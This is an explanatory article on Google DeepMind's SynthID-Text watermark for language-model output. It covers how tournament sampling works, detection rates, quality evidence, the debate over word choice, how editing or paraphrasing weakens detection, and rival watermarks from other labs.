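# SynthID-Text: Google DeepMind's open-source watermark for AI-generated text

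## What Google DeepMind released, and the problem it addresses

SynthID-Text is a method for watermarking text generated by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It leaves a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Readers do not notice the pattern, but anyone with the watermarking key, a secret number used to create the pattern, can test a text for it.

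Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released SynthID-Text on 23 October 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the algorithm and their tests of it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. Google DeepMind released reference code, *SynthID Text* (2024), the same day on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A second version, meant for working products, went into Transformers, a library maintained by the company Hugging Face that many developers use to run language models. Hugging Face developer gante (2024) merged that code the same day under the heading *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind)*, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) explained how to use it. Mullins (2024) announced in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* that Google had also added the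 tool to that toolkit, a set of resources for people who build AI products.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The developer's settings may then adjust these probabilities. For example, a higher temperature makes them more even, and top-*k* sampling discards all but the *k* most likely tokens. The resulting probabilities form the model distribution. The software draws the next token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

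After "My favourite fruit is", a language model might give mango, lychee, papaya and cherry a probability of 25% each, and any of them would do. Entropy measures how much real choice the probabilities leave. Four equally likely tokens have two bits of entropy. After "The capital of France is", the model might put 99% on "Paris" and 1% on one other token, and the entropy would be less than 0.1 bits.

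A watermark of this type needs that choice because its pattern consists of slightly unusual results in the random draws. When the next token is nearly certain, the draw almost always gives the same result, so it can't carry the pattern. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". A person and a machine would finish it identically, so the words can't show which of them wrote it, and forcing a different word would spoil the sentence. The same is true of a standard line of computer code.

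### Three ways to identify AI text

The uses of language models that worry people mostly depend on hiding the model's involvement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave in November 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. His examples were plagiarised essays, propaganda in blog comments, and imitating someone's style to incriminate them. Dathathri and colleagues compare three ways of detecting AI-generated text.

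A provider could keep a record of everything its model writes and search it for a match. This takes a lot of storage and coordination between companies, and the provider has to retain every user's conversations. Aaronson also raised the concern that it is hard to answer questions about one text without revealing something about how other people have used the system. Matches are also misleading for text with very little entropy. The record may well contain a list of the first hundred prime numbers, for example, but that is no evidence that a submitted copy of the list came from the model.

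Post hoc detectors estimate from the style or statistics of a finished text whether a machine wrote it. They need no record of generated text and no help from the provider, so in principle they cover every model. But Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors perform inconsistently, do badly on kinds of text unlike their training data, and may wrongly flag certain groups more often, including non-native speakers. Some have led to false accusations of cheating against students, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*. Retraining helps for a while, but these tools depend on differences between machine and human prose that may shrink as models improve.

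Watermarking avoids this dependence by deliberately adding a difference to the text. One way is to edit the finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting unusual Unicode characters. Another is to train the model to respond in a marked way to certain trigger phrases, which helps a company catch unauthorised use of its model but leaves ordinary output unmarked. Both can leave visible traces. SynthID-Text belongs to a third family, generative watermarks, which change how the software draws tokens as it generates text. Each provider has to switch the watermark on, which is hard to enforce when people run openly available models on their own machines. Editing the text also weakens the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues therefore regard the three approaches as complementary, and post hoc detection remains the fallback for text from providers that do not watermark.

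### The two watermarks it builds on

Aaronson's lecture contained the first of the two designs from which SynthID-Text descends. His design leaves the model unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to choose each token with the output of a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without its key. The function gives a score to each short run of tokens. When several tokens are equally likely to come next, the software picks the one with the highest score. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores, add them up over the whole text and find that the total is suspiciously high.

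The same principle works when the probabilities are unequal, though the mathematics is more complicated, and researchers now call the method Gumbel sampling. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson stressed that it changes only how the software uses the model's token probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype that seemed to give a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor, Aaronson said. The fear had some basis, since nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said in a company survey that the technology would put them off, according to Columbia Journalism Review, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

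Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced a more direct method in January 2023. Before each new token, their software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the "hard" version, the model may only use green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, a human writer who doesn't know them will choose red tokens about half the time, so even a dozen or so words with no red tokens are very unlikely to be human. This restriction causes problems in low-entropy text, where the next token is highly predictable. For example, "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", but if "Obama" is red, the model cannot write it.

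Their "soft" version instead adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token before the model turns scores into probabilities. Where many tokens are about equally good, the bonus tilts the choice strongly towards green. Where one token is far ahead, it wins regardless of colour. Detection is then a matter of counting. If a text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list takes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

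*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what would be expected by chance. In one watermarked passage of 36 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the expected count was nine and the actual count was 28. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

Gumbel sampling is non-distortionary, meaning that, averaged over the random seeds, it picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns. The soft red list is distortionary because it makes green tokens more likely, and strengthening the watermark reduces text quality somewhat. SynthID-Text can run in either mode, and Dathathri and colleagues compared it with Gumbel sampling in the non-distortionary mode and with the soft red list in the distortionary mode. They also reused the component of both earlier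 schemes that derives each step's random seed from the preceding tokens. Their main contribution is the next step, tournament sampling, in which candidate tokens drawn from the model compete on secret scores.

### From images to text

Google launched SynthID in 2023 to mark AI-generated images, and later extended it to audio. In the summer of that year, Google, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) explained that text took longer because watermarks had been much easier to develop for images. A sentence has far less room for unnoticed changes than an image, which has a huge number of pixels whose shade can shift a little.

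On 14 May 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* that it was extending its SynthID watermark to text in the Gemini app and website, and to video from its Veo model. It also promised a research paper and open-source code for the text watermark that summer. Both came out in October. By then, Google had tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic and was using it in the standard and paid versions of the chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues believe this was the first large-scale deployment of a generative text watermark.

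### What is open, and what a developer must add

Google DeepMind released the SynthID-Text algorithm, its code, and a set of human ratings. The *Nature* paper describes the algorithm in enough detail for others to rebuild it. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The ratings come from a controlled test in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma, Google's family of open models. They do not include the far larger body of feedback from Gemini users.

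Google did not release the keys it uses to mark Gemini's output. The watermark can't be detected without the right key, so a teacher or an editor can't use the open code to check whether an essay came from Gemini. Google announced a verification portal, *SynthID Detector*, in May 2025, but at first only for early testers on a waiting list (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*). In October 2025, Aaronson complained that Google had been "stingy" with access, which limited the watermark's usefulness to colleagues who wanted to know whether their students were cheating.

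Google DeepMind open-sourced only the text part of SynthID, but several news reports in October 2024 suggested a broader release. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* described the toolkit as covering images, audio, text and video, and Euronews (2024) wrote that SynthID "just became open-source". DeepMind's announcement on X, reproduced in Mezha.Media's *Google opens the source code of SynthID generated content recognition technology* (2024), refers to "our SynthID text watermarking tool", and Mullins likewise calls only SynthID for text open source.

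A developer must first create a key. In the Transformers version, this is a list of numbers, and Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 of them, randomly generated and different for each model. They have to stay private, because anyone who obtains them may be able to imitate the watermark. The developer also sets how many tokens are used to compute each token's scores. The suggested value is five, which covers the token itself and the four before it. A larger value makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to damage by editing the text. Adding the watermark takes a few extra lines of code and no retraining of the language model.

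Detection is more work. Hugging Face advises training a classifier, the Bayesian detector, on at least 10,000 examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Every new key needs a new detector, but models that split text into tokens in the same way can share a key and a detector if the training examples come from all of them. DeepMind's reference code also includes a simpler statistical detector, the weighted mean, which needs no training, but users must work out what score counts as a positive result at each length of text. The code is for research only. Its key is fixed and public, and Google DeepMind warns that one of its hashing functions is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure.

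### The stated aim, and the first reactions

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, said in remarks carried by Euronews that other developers could now find out whether a text had come from their own models. This is a fairly narrow purpose. Each company can use its keys to recognise its own output, but a general test for AI text would require most large providers to mark their text and let others check it. DeepMind had written in May that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet", and Kohli told Axios that the text tool was very accurate but "not 100% foolproof".

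John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who works on text watermarks, told Axios that detection is much easier when the engineers at Google and OpenAI are trying to help. He also thought watermarks could be valuable to regulators, who currently have no way of knowing how much of the material on Facebook or X is AI-generated. Watermarks from the five largest providers would make that far easier to estimate. He was more cautious about their use by teachers, who would have to reason carefully about what a detector's result means because it is a probability.

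*Nature* published an editorial alongside the paper, part of which appears in the University of Maryland's *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*. The editorial called the work an important milestone but noted that the basic approach was not new, naming Aaronson and Kirchenbauer. It said the technique "is in its infancy", a line Columbia Journalism Review quoted the following week, and that companies and regulators were still some way from confidently telling whether a person or a machine had written a given text.

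## How SynthID-Text marks text, and whether it affects quality

SynthID-Text leaves the model distribution as it is and replaces only the random draw that picks each token from it.

### From the key to the next token

The software first computes a seed, a number that determines the results of the pseudorandom steps that follow. It does this by feeding the last four tokens and the watermarking key into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output. To anyone without the key, the output looks random.

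The seed then determines the g-values. For each candidate token, the software hashes the token with the seed and a layer number, then converts the result to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each layer is a round of the tournament, so a token has a separate g-value for each round. "Overcast" might score 1 in the first round and 0 in the second, and after four different words it would have a new set of scores. The watermark therefore has no fixed list of words to promote. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, proved that no other split between 0 and 1 makes the watermark easier to detect.

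In a three-layer tournament, the software draws 2³ = 8 candidate tokens from the model's distribution, and likely tokens may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-layer g-value advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners then compete on their second-layer g-values, and the last two on their third-layer g-values. The final winner becomes the next token. Because every candidate comes from the model's distribution, the tournament can't produce a token to which the model gave zero probability.

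Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers in most of their experiments. Played out literally, that would take 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The software can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities and make one draw at the end. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, give the formula for g-values that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With g-values of 0 or 1 and ties split evenly, it becomes very simple. Each layer multiplies a token's probability by

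1 + *g* − *G*,

where *g* is the token's own g-value and *G* is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1.

### One layer worked by hand

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which explains the company's own version of SynthID-Text, uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could well be "grey" or "overcast". Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "chilly" 0.2, and only "overcast" has a g-value of 1. In a one-layer tournament, the software draws two candidates.

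Overcast wins if at least one of the two draws produces it, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Grey wins if both draws produce it (0.25). It also wins half of the ties between grey and chilly, which occur with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so its total is 0.35. The same calculation gives chilly 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14.

With this seed, overcast has overtaken grey. Other seeds favour other words. There are eight ways to give three tokens a g-value of 0 or 1, all equally likely, and they lead to these probabilities:

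| Tokens with a g-value of 1 | Grey | Overcast | Chilly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Grey | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Overcast | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Chilly | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Grey and overcast | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Grey and chilly | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Overcast and chilly | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

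The averages are exactly the model's original probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion. It holds for any set of probabilities because *g* and *G* both average one half, which makes the multiplier 1 + *g* − *G* average 1. Each layer has independent g-values, so adding layers doesn't break the property.

### The score, and why some text carries little signal

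Although the average probabilities stay the same, the winning tokens have g-values of 1 more often than chance would allow. To test a text, the detector recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the g-values of the token that actually appears there, and takes the mean. For a text of *T* tokens and a tournament of *m* layers,

Score = (1 / *mT*) × the sum of all the tokens' g-values in all the layers.

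The detector needs only the text, the key and the hash functions. It doesn't run the language model or need the prompt, which someone checking an essay would rarely have. In the comments under *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that detecting the watermark without the prompt was the main technical problem the original 2022 scheme solved.

Unwatermarked text has an expected score of 0.5, since its writer had no way of favouring the 1s. For watermarked text, the expected score depends on how often the two competitors in a match are different tokens. The probability that they are the same is the sum of the squared probabilities, *C*. When they are the same, the winner's g-value is 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless both tokens score 0, so the chance is three quarters. The expected g-value of a one-layer winner is therefore

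*C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

In the weather example, *C* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the expected g-value is 0.655. If one token is certain, *C* is 1 and the expected g-value is 0.5, the same as for unwatermarked text. If "Paris" has a probability of 99% and one other token has 1%, the expected g-value is 0.505.

Even a small excess becomes noticeable over a whole text. A 200-token text scored over 30 layers has 6,000 g-values, and by Omidi and colleagues' formula, an unwatermarked text of that size has only a 1% chance of scoring above about 0.515.

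The formula also explains why facts carry little signal. When one word is almost certain, nearly all the candidates in the tournament are the same token, so the g-values have little effect on which token wins. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark for the same reason, though comments in the code leave more room for it. Aaronson, however, thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, or write *a* + *b* instead of *b* + *a*. The signal also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further.

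Deeper layers add less because each one uses up some of the available entropy. After one layer in the weather example, the average value of *C* rises from 0.38 to 0.43, so the expected g-value in the second layer falls to 0.642. In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that, on average, a non-distortionary layer can't increase the entropy left for the next one. In their tests on 250-token texts, going from 20 layers to 30 barely changed the detection rate with the model Llama-3.2-3B. With Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 85.5% at 25 layers to 83.2% at 30. Weakening each layer by mixing a fifth of its input probabilities into its output raised Mistral's 30-layer rate to 87.4%.

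Omidi and colleagues proved that as layers are added, detection with the mean score first improves and then gets worse, while detection with the Bayesian score levels off. They explain that once only one token is left in contention, each further layer adds only noise to the mean score.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Single-token non-distortion is the weakest of several guarantees, and it does not cover repeated seeds. If the same four tokens recur in a long answer, they produce the same seed and the same g-values, so the tournament favours the same continuation again. This can make the text repetitive or even trap it in a loop.

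SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used for watermarking. When one recurs, it draws the next token normally, without a tournament. If the list covers a single response, the scheme is single-sequence non-distortionary. This means that, averaged over random keys, any complete response is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark. A list that covers the last *K* responses extends the guarantee to *K* responses taken together, but a longer list takes more computation and leaves more tokens unmarked, which makes detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used *K* = 1, which they call non-distortionary SynthID-Text.

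With *K* = 1, the software clears its list after every response. If a user asks the same question again, the new answer starts with the same context, seed and preferences. Each answer on its own has the right probabilities, but the answers resemble one another more than they would without a watermark. The paper's supplementary material, as quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), acknowledges this and adds that the effect could lower the quality of a system that generates many responses and picks the best. Gumbel sampling allows even less variation, because a given seed and set of probabilities always produce the same token, whereas the tournament leaves some room for chance. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text kept more variety than Gumbel sampling at a given level of detectability.

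Developers who care more about detection can use the distortionary setting, in which more than two tokens compete in each match. With three competitors in the weather example, the winner's expected g-value rises from 0.655 to about 0.73. But the probabilities no longer average out to the originals. Grey falls from 0.5 to 0.485, while overcast rises to 0.306 and chilly to 0.209. This shift toward less likely words is small in a single layer but grows with more layers and competitors.

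### The cost in speed

Watermarking adds little to the time a model takes to generate text. Dathathri and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on four of Google's AI chips. The model took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and the soft red list 0.28%. The extra work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for larger models.

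Commercial systems often speed up text generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine it with a watermark. One preserves the full watermark signal but may slow generation, and the other preserves the speed but may weaken the signal. They tested the faster version with Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, and the large model accepted about as many drafted tokens as it did without a watermark.

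### The evidence on quality

The largest test took place in Gemini. Google sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

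In a smaller test, raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation of several sentences. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no loss of ability either.

These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't make a chatbot noticeably less useful, but weaker evidence about style. The thumbs rates count only the answers that somebody chose to rate, and Gemini users saw one version of each answer, so they couldn't compare wording. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argued that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. The side-by-side test did let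 raters compare wording, but its questions asked for explanations, where style matters less than in fiction or poetry. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* pointed to a pair of answers from that test, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". A rater may well find both acceptable even though a careful writer would not treat them as the same.

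Both tests also evaluated each response separately, so they couldn't detect a loss of variety between responses. Neither test measured safety. Hale (2026) reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that researchers found watermarking can change how reliably a model follows its safety rules.

### The dispute over word choice

The argument about quality became heated in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text. Gruber objected that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a good writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wanted the model to choose the best word every time, and argued that a watermark must sometimes make it choose a worse one.

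Several writers, including the blogger Sean Goedecke, replied that the model already draws at random from a range of acceptable words rather than always choosing the best one. The watermark only replaces the source of that randomness. Daniel Jalkut argued in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that a changed choice is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. Aaronson argued that a model's whole answer is one sample from a vast number of possible answers, nearly all about equally good, which leaves plenty of room to influence which one the model produces.

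The table above supports this reply. One seed makes "overcast" more likely than "grey", but others make it less likely, and these effects balance exactly. Gruber's claim that the method must lower quality would be a fair criticism of a distortionary watermark. Google DeepMind may have added to the confusion by publicly explaining that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores" without mentioning that the adjustments cancel out on average.

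Gruber answered in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). He accepted that models choose words at random, but argued that ordinary randomness is meant to improve the prose, while the watermark's randomness has another purpose. He thought it possible, though highly unlikely, that quality would not suffer. This argument doesn't work for a single response, because the purpose of a random draw has no effect on its result. If every possible answer is as likely as before, so are the good ones.

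The non-distortion argument is weaker when someone reads more than one response. Non-distortion is guaranteed only on average over random keys, but a provider may use the same key for a long time, and the same key and context always give the same g-values. Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which players replace dice rolls with the digits of pi, starting from a random digit. In SynthID-Text, the key and the preceding words determine the starting digit, so a second game from the same position would tend to go the same way.

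Keyvan argues that this affects ordinary users, for example when they press "retry" to replace a sentence they dislike. It could also mislead anyone who asks a model the same question several times and trusts the most common answer, because the answers are less independent than they seem. In a small test, the consultant Natzir Turrado gave a watermarked open model the same prompt five times. Four of the answers began almost identically, while three of the unwatermarked answers opened differently from one another. Five answers are far too few to measure the effect, but the paper's supplementary material predicts an effect of this kind. Keyvan found no sign in the paper that Google had tested the effect with human readers.

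Some critics object to the watermark even if it doesn't affect quality. M.G. Siegler called it an awful precedent for a company to manipulate its product's output this way, "especially if you don't notice". Gruber also objected to a hidden mark that only the provider can check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI model is already the product of thousands or millions of decisions, many unrelated to what a particular customer wants. This disagreement is about whether a provider may use a customer's text for its own purposes, so it can't be settled by showing that the watermark is non-distorting.

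## How well detection works, and how editing weakens it

The detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as watermarked. A lower threshold catches more watermarked text but also flags more unwatermarked text. The true-positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a detector that flagged every text would have a true-positive rate of 100%.

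Dathathri and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 1%. They scored thousands of human-written texts, set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it, and measured what share of the watermarked texts scored above the same threshold.

### The 2024 tests

Google DeepMind tested detection on text from three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, at three temperatures. The prompts came from ELI5, the collection of English questions also used in the side-by-side quality test. For the non-distortionary watermark, it used 10,000 prompts, and the unwatermarked texts were human answers to 10,000 ELI5 questions. It compared texts cut to the same length, such as 200 tokens.

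The detection rate depends on the length of the text, the model and the temperature, so the results are curves rather than a single headline accuracy figure. At any length, SynthID-Text detected more texts than Gumbel sampling. Its lead was larger at low temperatures, where the model has less choice, and the two methods were close when entropy was high. In the distortionary mode, SynthID-Text had substantially higher detection rates than the soft red list for the same loss of quality, measured by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Detection also worked about equally well in different languages, whereas post hoc detectors do badly on languages missing from their training data.

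The detector can also abstain when a score falls in an uncertain middle range. Dathathri and colleagues used this option to reach a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, excluding the texts on which the detector abstained. If it abstained on 40% of watermarked texts, for example, it would catch 95% of the other 60%, or 57% of all watermarked texts.

These main tests used unedited text from models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, whose more predictable text may be harder to detect.

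### Length and entropy

A one-layer tournament shows how much both matter. In the weather example, the watermark raised the expected g-value from 0.5 to 0.655, a shift of 0.155. The mean of 200 random 0s and 1s has a standard error of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, so if every token in a 200-token text had that much choice, the shift would be about 4.4 standard errors. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 2.3 standard errors, and roughly 98% of such texts would score above it and be detected.

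If the model instead gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5% at every step, the shift is only 0.024, or about 0.7 standard errors, and the detector would catch about 5% of texts. Longer texts are easier to detect, but the improvement is slow because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the length. To catch half the texts, the detector would need about 56 tokens in the first example and about 2,400 in this one. Thirty layers give a stronger signal than one, but they depend on entropy in the same way.

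Experiments show similar effects. When He and colleagues tested Gumbel sampling on three open models, the best existing detector missed 18.5% of 200-token texts at a temperature of 0.3 but only 0.6% at 0.7. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) also counts computer code among the hardest kinds of text to watermark.

For SynthID-Text itself, Chen and colleagues measured detection at much stricter false-positive rates than 1%. They used 30 layers and prompts from C4, a large collection of web text:

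| Model and text length | Caught at 0.1% false positives | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 150 tokens | 75.1% | 68.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 250 tokens | 93.8% | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 150 tokens | 73.1% | 58.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 250 tokens | 91.9% | 83.2% | 75.0% |

At the strictest threshold, an extra 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, raises the detection rate for Mistral-7B from under half to three quarters.

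### Why a small false-positive rate can still mislead

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays written by people and 100 written by a watermarked chatbot. A detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 80 of the chatbot's essays and 100 of the human ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. If half of all the essays had come from the chatbot, about 99% of the flags would be correct. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts checked, which the person checking usually doesn't know.

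A stricter threshold greatly reduces false flags. The same university would get about 94 correct flags and 10 false ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the 93.8% detection rate that Chen and colleagues measured for 250-token texts from Llama. Very low false-positive rates are hard to confirm by experiment, because a test on 10,000 human texts can't reliably measure an error that happens once in 100,000. Some of SynthID-Text's scoring methods avoid this problem by calculating how likely a score is to arise by chance, but the Bayesian detector requires the developer to set the threshold from examples.

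OpenAI had a similar worry about the text watermark it developed but did not release. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that the company thought even a low false positive rate would be a problem across large volumes of text.

### Editing, paraphrasing and translation

Each seed comes from the preceding four tokens, so replacing one token removes the signal at that position and the next four. If someone replaces a random 10% of the tokens, each position has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping its signal, because its own token and the four before it must all survive. If they replace 25%, the chance falls to 24% (0.75⁵).

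For the 200-token weather text, this would cut the signal from 4.4 standard errors to 2.6 and then to 1.0. The share of texts caught would fall from about 98% to about 60% and then to 10%. A watermark that used only one preceding token as context would keep 56% of its signal after a quarter of the tokens changed, but one-token contexts recur far more often.

Deleting a paragraph does less damage. The seeds depend on nearby words, not on position in the document, so only the four tokens after the cut lose their signal, although the detector has less text to work with. Pasting watermarked text into a longer human-written document lowers the overall score even if none of its words change. If 200 weather-type tokens are in a 2,000-token document, the average shift falls to a tenth of its original size and the signal drops from 4.4 standard errors to about 1.4.

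Paraphrasing breaks up most runs of five tokens, and translation replaces nearly all of them. Translating the text back into the original language doesn't restore the watermark, because the translation software selects the new words. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing by a language model weakens the watermark, but point out that such paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly.

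In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025), Han, Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing watermarked text, pasting it into other text, or back-translating it can each significantly reduce detection. How much back-translation reduced detection depended on the quality of the machine translation, so results for one language may not hold for another. Their alternative, SynGuard, ties part of the watermark to the text's meaning and remained easier to detect after rewording that preserved the meaning.

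In 2024, OpenAI said that its unreleased watermark withstood paraphrasing but not translation or rewriting by another model, according to The Decoder. Users could also defeat it by having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting that character. OpenAI concluded that getting around its detector was "trivial". The special-character method would also work against SynthID-Text. If a chatbot writes a symbol after every word, the software computes the seeds with the symbols in place. Once the user deletes the symbols, the detector computes different seeds for almost the whole text.

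### OpenAI's figures for its own watermark

OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where there is less choice of words.

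The figure in Rijo's headline comes from a test on longer passages. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a newspaper report in China Science Daily, says the detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. These are steep losses for fairly light editing. They are close to the rough calculation above for SynthID-Text, although the two watermarks and the text lengths differ.

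textGrain is a separate method from the same family as SynthID-Text. Xiang Li, the first author of its technical report, explained it to 樊 with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". In a simplified version, half of the possible keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. A one-layer tournament does much the same, except that the probabilities become 75% and 25%, or stay equal when both words have the same g-value. What textGrain adds is a budget for how much of the model's remaining freedom of choice, measured as entropy, the watermark may use up. Li also warned that settings tuned on English would need adjusting for Chinese.

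OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID's text watermark, but it published no figures for those comparisons, according to Rijo.

### Newer watermarks and better detectors

Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta also reported improvements on SynthID-Text with *TextSeal* (2026). Their method starts from Gumbel sampling and alternates at random between two secret keys, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice, and uses a smaller model to estimate how much choice it had. In tests on 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B, TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text for the same variety of output. The detector also searches for individual watermarked passages, so it could confidently find watermarked text in documents ten times as long as the watermarked part,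 where methods that score the whole document failed.

Sander and colleagues also cite a large 2025 comparison in which ordinary Gumbel sampling balanced detectability and quality far better than the other methods, including SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind had found the opposite, but it scored SynthID-Text with the Bayesian detector, so the ranking may depend on the detector as well as the watermark.

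The most recent figures come from *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026. Mistral reported that its new watermark was detectable in 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It was detected more often than SynthID-Text, textGrain and the second version of TextSeal when all of them reduced variety by similar amounts. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Mistral have now each reported that their own method matches or beats the alternatives they tested, so a comparison by a group without its own watermark would be more convincing.

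A better detector can find more watermarked text even when the watermark stays the same. Mistral's detector found more of TextSeal's watermarked responses than TextSeal's official detector did. He et al. tried eight standard statistical tests on three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. These tests use the whole spread of token scores, not only their average. For 400-token texts with Gumbel sampling at a temperature of 0.3, the best test reduced the share of missed texts from 15.1% to 2.9%. The tests also improved detection after 10% or 20% of the words were deleted or replaced with synonyms. A provider could therefore improve its detector later and apply it to text already in circulation.

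### Can any watermark survive rewriting?

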